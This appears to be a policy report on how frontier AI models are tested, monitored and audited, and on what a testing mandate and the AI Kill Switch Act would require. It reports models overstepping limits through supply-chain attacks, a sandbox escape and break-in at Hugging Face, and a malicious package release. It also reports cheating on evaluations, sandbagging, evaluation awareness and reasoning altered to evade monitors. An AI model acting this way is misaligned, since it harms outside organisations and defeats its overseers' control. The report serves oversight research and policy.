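Access to a model's chain of thought also matters. Models like Astra write out this reasoning before they answer, and users normally don't see it in full. Apollo could read it for two of its three days of testing. AISI could read it too, and found cases in which Astra asked the user for permission, recognized that the reply was only an automated message, and went ahead anyway.

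Fine-tuning access lets testers train a copy of the model further to check whether someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals or improve a dangerous skill. OpenAI acknowledges that fine-tuning, better prompts or longer runs might reveal more than its own tests did. A helpful-only version lacks the refusals, but testing it doesn't show what extra training, such as on virology data, would add.

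### What AISI did and found

AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach a real network. Other language models simulated the outside world, so if Astra contacted the volunteers who maintained a piece of open-source software, a model wrote their replies.

When AISI did not specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which corrupt a software component to reach the people who use it. Astra created fake identities and made useful contributions to a project to gain its developers' trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%.

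After AISI published its own account, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported a higher rate than OpenAI's card did. AISI's simulations have produced rates from 0.4% to 29.2% for one model, so a legal limit on failures would have to specify the exact scenarios.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra made such attacks more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had found the reverse in its own test, where it gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a vulnerable system outside the assignment as a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

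Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's planted targets were part of the test's own infrastructure, whereas AISI's were outside projects on what looked like the open internet. The drop from 12% to 0.4% also suggests that Astra mostly oversteps when its limits are unclear. OpenAI warns that its test covered only two planted services and does not show that the model would respect every boundary. AISI is still investigating how much Astra's behavior depended on suspecting that the scenario was simulated. But anyone who read only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the new model was safer in this respect, which is a good reason to have outsiders design some of the tests.

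### Capability tests in cybersecurity

The usual cyber test is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is harder because the model has to move through a whole simulated network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI used both on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

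Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough success rate, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% if the attempts were independent. The result also depended on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, as performance was still improving at that limit. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

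AISI has since built harder ranges. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs on the most demanding one, a simulation of a hardened corporate network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At this pace, a fixed list of tasks in a regulation would quickly go out of date.

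OpenAI ran a larger set of cyber tests on GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

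The company's experts also had the model, Astra, attack a hardened browser and operating system in a lab. They supervised it but offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

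Irregular, an outside firm, got slightly less dramatic results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nonetheless decided that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, one version of which requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". How many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI took the more cautious view.

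### Biology and autonomy

Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by having them make one. OpenAI instead asks questions about laboratory work and compares the scores with those of human experts. Four tests inform its High rating:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
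| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third result depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold. It declined or only partly answered another 16, and if OpenAI counts those as correct, the total is 54, which is above the threshold. Counting them as correct is cautious because the model may be withholding an ability. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores. By that method, the result would be 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. A regulation that used test scores would need to specify how to count refusals, because a developer could otherwise lower its model's apparent ability by training it to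 refuse.

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. It did not reach the threshold on any of OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical level. The company set most of those thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary.

Autonomy tests measure how much a model could do without people, especially in AI research. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The model scored 78%, which the company says is still below its threshold for High. AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage safety research while working inside an AI company, and found no instance of it. AISI had earlier run such tests on pre-release snapshots of two Anthropic models.

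Testers also have to check how a model got its score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

### Human uplift studies

Besides testing a model's knowledge with question sets, researchers can run a human uplift study to measure how much the model helps people do a task. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and compare how well the groups do. For biology, the most informative version takes place in a wet lab, where people handle real but harmless materials.

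OpenAI lists earlier wet-lab studies among its evidence and says that further ones might change Astra's High rating. The question sets could overstate the danger, because a novice with excellent advice can still contaminate every sample, or understate it if the model is good at noticing a beginner's mistakes.

These studies need many volunteers. Suppose 10 of 50 people with the model complete a lab procedure, and 4 of 50 without it do. The difference is 12 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the study could not rule out that the model made no difference. A larger study would take longer to recruit and run, and would be hard to fit into the 30 days of government access in Trump's June order. A mandate could let a developer rely on a recent study of a similar model, and require a new one only when the model's abilities have clearly grown.

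### Testing the safeguards

Testers then turn the safeguards on and try to get around them. SecureBio sent Astra requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and the safeguarded version refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. On OpenAI's set of severe biology requests, Astra gave safe answers 99.8% of the time. The two organizations used different requests and may disagree about what a model should refuse, so neither 82.9% nor 99.8% is a general refusal rate.

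Four private red-teaming companies also searched for jailbreaks. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked forbidden behavior and left the model able to do the task well, and none of the four found one that qualified. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added defenses against them. OpenAI measured the chip time for part of this search, which used about 200,000 hours.

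Access may explain the difference. OpenAI's testers could often read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules that its filters apply. The outside companies had less access, though they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. Outside testers would probably find still less under a mandate that gave them only a normal customer account.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts to get a forbidden answer from a model and all of them fail. Assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding. The probability of 300 failures in a row is:

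(1 − *p*)^300

To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. When there are no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

If a popular product received 10 million comparable requests a day, a limit of 1 percent would mean that up to 100,000 of them could succeed. The true number might also be zero, because the test only sets an upper limit. To lower that limit to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million attempts with no successes.

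Attackers can also try again. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.1%, the chance is about 26%. This is one reason developers monitor accounts and ban users who keep probing, in addition to training models to refuse.

Some of the tests on Astra were much larger. Apollo ran 20,000 simulations in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. The upper limit on its falsification rate in these simulations is therefore about 0.015%, or 150 cases in a million. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and flagged 34 for serious misbehavior, such as using a password without permission. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

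The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent. Testers may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one trick than from the first 10. The calculation also applies only to the kind of situation tested. OpenAI could not have learned how Astra would behave in AISI's scenario by repeating its own planted-shortcut test more times. Apollo considered its own low rates weak evidence because it had little time and the model often recognized that it was being tested.

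### From results to a release decision

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's rules allow the release of a model rated Critical but require stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, the company wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

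OpenAI released the model despite AISI's findings. It published them in the system card and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can halt a task. OpenAI alone decided that this was enough, though it may well have been a reasonable response, since AISI had run its tests with protections switched off.

On September 28, the day AISI published its account, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it sometimes tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI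 Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

This is good evidence that testing can change a release without any legal duty, even when the developer has something to lose, because OpenAI gave up a major product a day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that voluntary testing is reliable. Jain said that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name them. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether another developer would have released it. If a new model mainly has to match the previous model's score, the standard also depends on how safe the previous model was.

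### What a mandate would have to settle

An order that only told developers to "red-team frontier models before release" would leave the important decisions to them. An order first needs to specify who does the testing. Developers know their models best and have the most computing power, but Astra's case suggests that at least one tester should be free to design its own scenarios. CAISI is the obvious candidate. It would need enough staff to test several companies' models at once, and some protection from officials who dislike its findings. Private testers could add capacity, though a firm that depends on a developer for access and future work has a reason to test leniently. An auditor would have the separate job of checking that the developer ran the tests it reports.

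The order would also have to define the version of the model being tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's public name covers a combination of weights, instructions, filters and software that the provider can change without notice. They collected 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using an identifier that the company supplies with its answers. None of the names stayed stable enough to tie a safety finding to one system. A developer could pass a test in March and be serving a materially different system under the same name in April. The order could require a record of the exact configuration tested, and a new test after any change to the weights or a major change to the safeguards.

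Short testing periods are another problem. Apollo had three days with Astra. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A minimum testing period of several weeks would help. So would a minimum amount of computing power and number of attempts, because a tester who can run the model only 50 times in a month will miss rare failures.

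What counts as failing depends on the kind of test. A high score on a hacking benchmark shows that a model is capable, and a regulator might respond by demanding better safeguards. A test of safeguards checks whether they block dangerous requests, and a safeguard that lets them through has failed. For safeguard tests, the order could set a limit in advance, such as an attack success rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Demonstrating that would take about 3,000 independent attempts, none of them successful. Officials would still have to keep updating the attacks, or developers would train their models to resist the ones on the list.

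Finally, the order would have to specify what happens when a model fails the test, which Biden's order did not. It could delay the release until the developer has fixed the problem and an outside tester has repeated the test. OpenAI delayed Astra in a similar way, but decided for itself when the fixes were good enough. An automatic ban would be the strictest option, but it could block a useful model over a flaw that takes a week to fix.

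## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the limits of testing before release

Delaying a model's release until the developer fixes a problem does little to prevent harm that the model causes before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype "never intended for public release".

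### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards and in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no direct internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any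 task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they thought it might reject their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were concerned about, so the break-in didn't help them.

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
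| June 27 | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided that they did not need to stop it. |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI cut off the agents' access, made repairs and resumed cyber tests. |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and built a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
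| July 19–21 | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its role. |

On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* points out that the damage might have been worse at a company without a dedicated security team.

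Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Leading commercial models refused to help with this analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

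OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused part of its training of models intended for release. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

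### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so they got online without breaking out of it.

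In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

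Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who made 300 runs would have a 1.3% chance of seeing at least one such incident, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. These estimates are rough because the runs involved different models and tasks.

Government testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately given it access. A mandate would lead to more such tests, many with safeguards switched off, so it should set containment and monitoring rules for everyone who runs them, including outside testers.

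### When should a duty begin?

A duty to test models before public release would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype and would have done little about GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Sol had already been through a government review and was released to the public on July 9, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A duty could begin at four points:

| Trigger | Would it have applied in July? | Main cost |
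|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Yes, to both models | It covers many experiments that come to nothing. |
| Capability threshold | Yes, if OpenAI had measured the models in time | Someone has to run potentially dangerous tests to find out which models qualify. |
| Internal use | Yes, if "use" includes testing | It can slow research. |
| Release | Only to GPT-5.6 Sol | It leaves earlier harm uncovered. |

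Biden's 2023 order applied at the earliest stage, because it required companies to report planned training. There is no model to test at that point, but the government can ask about security and monitoring, which would have been useful in 2026. The prototype's training runs took place in May and June, when agents first learned to exchange messages. In the same months, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki, according to a Reuters report summarized in International Business Times' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks*.

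A capability threshold puts most of the burden on dangerous models. But OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how capable its models were, so a duty triggered by the result would have started too late to cover that test. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring small, well-contained tests at set points during training.

A duty triggered by internal use would address this kind of incident most directly, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also covers internal use. The burden on developers depends on what the duty requires. If each internal version needed a 30-day outside review, a developer that produced a new version every week would soon have four or five waiting. OpenAI says its pause brought significant costs and delays.

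Requiring tests at release costs the least and is the easiest to enforce, because few models are released and release dates are public. The most sensible arrangement is probably to start with light duties (containment, monitoring and incident reporting) from the first training run, then add a full outside test before wide internal use or release.

A president could probably use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to ask about the early stages, while a purchasing clause works best for models that agencies buy.

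### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-timed test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early example from September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 openly showed this awareness about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterward. When Anthropic suppressed some internal signals associated with suspicion, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

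OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later versions to always recognize when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes its approach. The card does not establish that, but if he is right, good behavior in tests will be weak evidence of good behavior outside them.

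Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know whether they would have stopped on the real internet. OpenAI's alignment researchers describe a related problem in which a model correctly recognizes a safety test but wrongly concludes that the testers will reward it for following every instruction.

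A regulator therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a few points from its safety score. The possibility of such awareness also makes GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's planted-shortcut test less reassuring. OpenAI designed that test with the Hugging Face incident in mind, and Astra may have avoided the shortcut because it looked like a trap.

### Abilities that tests miss

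Testers can also fail to draw out an ability that a model has, a problem known as under-elicitation. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar games. With a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. If a law set a threshold of 80% on such a test, the setup would determine whether the model exceeded it.

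The agents that drove the July incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning and shared their discoveries with each other. OpenAI believes that this took them well beyond what any one agent might have achieved. A tester who ran a more modest test, such as giving a single agent an hour, would have left out both conditions and badly underestimated what the agents could do.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A bigger computing budget would not fix this, because the underperformance is deliberate.

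### Better tests and continued monitoring

A mandate could require testers to use the strongest known setup, fine-tune a copy of the model, let agents work in teams, and spend as much on computing as a serious attacker would. To reduce evaluation awareness, testers can replay real tasks or, as Anthropic did, suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. These methods make tests more expensive, and the stronger setups also make containment more important.

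Developers can also repeat their tests. Anthropic's tests now include a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution, modeled on its own incidents. Such a test mostly catches failures that have already happened, but it is still worth running on each new model. Developers should also retest an existing model when they give it new tools or much more time to work, since either can change what it can do.

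Monitoring, both inside the company and after release, can catch some of what the tests miss. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had not run its monitors on those tests, but a fairly simple rule could have required it to.

But OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on models' written reasoning, and newer models are better at controlling what they write there. When the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitors. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. Monitors also need to examine what a model does, and Anthropic found that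 its live blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviors.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in late July. The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the incident added urgency to a proposal already under way. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cites the hacks as a reason to act quickly. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as in committee.

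The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users and suspend particular accounts, and they would have 15 days to report a "covered incident".

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that such an incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions.

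A covered incident includes a system hiding its actions from a monitor, resisting a shutdown or pursuing goals nobody intended. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may exclude the July incident. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents attacked a real company, but the text does not settle this. Without the exclusion, the alert of June 27 might have started the 15-day reporting period, and OpenAI's report would have been due on July 12, during the break-in.

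OpenAI's main problem in July was that for more than a week it did not know it needed to stop its tests. A kill switch would not have solved this, because the company could already stop them, and began doing so on July 19. Automatic shutdown would help more if the monitoring behind it was good. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI told two House Democrats it is developing this capability.

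The security objection is that a hostile government or criminal group could take control of the switch and turn off a service that hospitals and banks rely on. The agents in July gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a model might also reach a poorly protected switch and disable it. The bill reduces the first risk somewhat because the company, not the government, would operate the switch. Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but there is no security standard for the switch. A rule could require companies to keep the switch on a separate network and have two people approve a full shutdown. No such switch would work on the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face ran on its own machines, because the model's developer had no control over that copy.

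## How an independent audit of an AI developer works

Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff looked into an alert about the test and let the test continue. An outside auditor could have discovered this decision by reading the alert logs and interviewing the people involved, but not by testing the models. Outsiders rarely get this kind of access to a frontier developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, got more than most when it studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026.

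### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. If each model helps build the next, dangerous abilities could appear before the company has safeguards for them. METR worked from August 12 to October 29 and published its report on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

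Anthropic gave METR a large amount of internal data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of that data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing use, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a predefined range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data, so METR depended partly on employees of the company it was assessing.

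The main measurement used an index in which Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, Anthropic's progress over the last year would have taken about two years. Overall, METR judged that the models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

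Access to unreleased models affected the answer. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity differs from a whole company's progress. METR also listed reasons to doubt its own estimate. The index covers tasks with easily checked results, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025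 may have been unusually slow.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and the conclusions did depend on it. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

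Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". This concern is reasonable because a faster race would increase the risk METR was studying. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

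METR had less trouble with an earlier project studying the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The methods behind faster research are probably a more valuable secret, which may explain the difference.

A government could avoid much of this problem by reading the full report in confidence. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. The Commerce Department might also try to get it under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

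### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Outside examiners test a model, check whether a developer follows its own rules, or judge whether those rules and the reasoning behind them are good enough. Less often, they measure how fast a company's research is moving, as METR did.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Evaluators can also test a company's internal defenses. In a project published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same successfully at OpenAI.

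A compliance check compares a company's conduct with its promises. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. An auditor would ask whether Anthropic measured the speed-up properly, acknowledged reaching the threshold and then took the precautions it had promised. The auditor would also look for undisclosed lapses. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed some lapses in its August 2026 risk report, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

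After METR finished its assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On November 10, five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the announcement, because McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood.

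A company can comply perfectly with a weak policy, so someone also has to judge adequacy. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions.

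In its August report, Anthropic accepted that AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On November 5, METR published both its assessment of the company and a review of the August report's section on automated research. The "twice" in METR's assessment does not directly contradict Anthropic, because METR compared progress with an earlier period, used data up to October, and attributed only part of the increase to AI.

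An order that required "an audit" without saying what kind would probably lead to compliance checks, the kind of audit least threatening to developers. The auditors promised in the September accord have a similar job.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. It proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. It would examine misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

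Since two audits can differ greatly in depth, the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | Best current practice, recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
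| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent it runs internally. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and try it on a few agents. For AAL-2, the auditor might sample the logs, compare them with records of computing use and ask engineers about any gaps. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had altered the logs or kept some agents on machines the auditor never saw.

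METR's access at Anthropic was similar in depth to AAL-2, but METR used it for a narrow set of questions. A full audit at that level would also have covered areas such as security against theft.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Those facts can change quickly. METR's work shows that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An annual audit could miss several generations of models, so their proposal combines periodic reviews with automated monitoring and a new review after a major release or serious incident.

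Some of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could gain work or influence if audits became common. This is a reason to want evidence on how much access auditors need, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### What an auditor can see

Access to a developer can mean several things:

- **Queries only.** The auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would. Some arrangements also show the probability that the model gave to each word.
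- **Internals.** A model passes text through many layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. An auditor who can read them may find signs of deception that are missing from the answer. With the weights, the auditor can also retrain a copy.
- **Training records.** These show what data and rewards shaped the model, and can reveal whether the developer trained it on the test questions.
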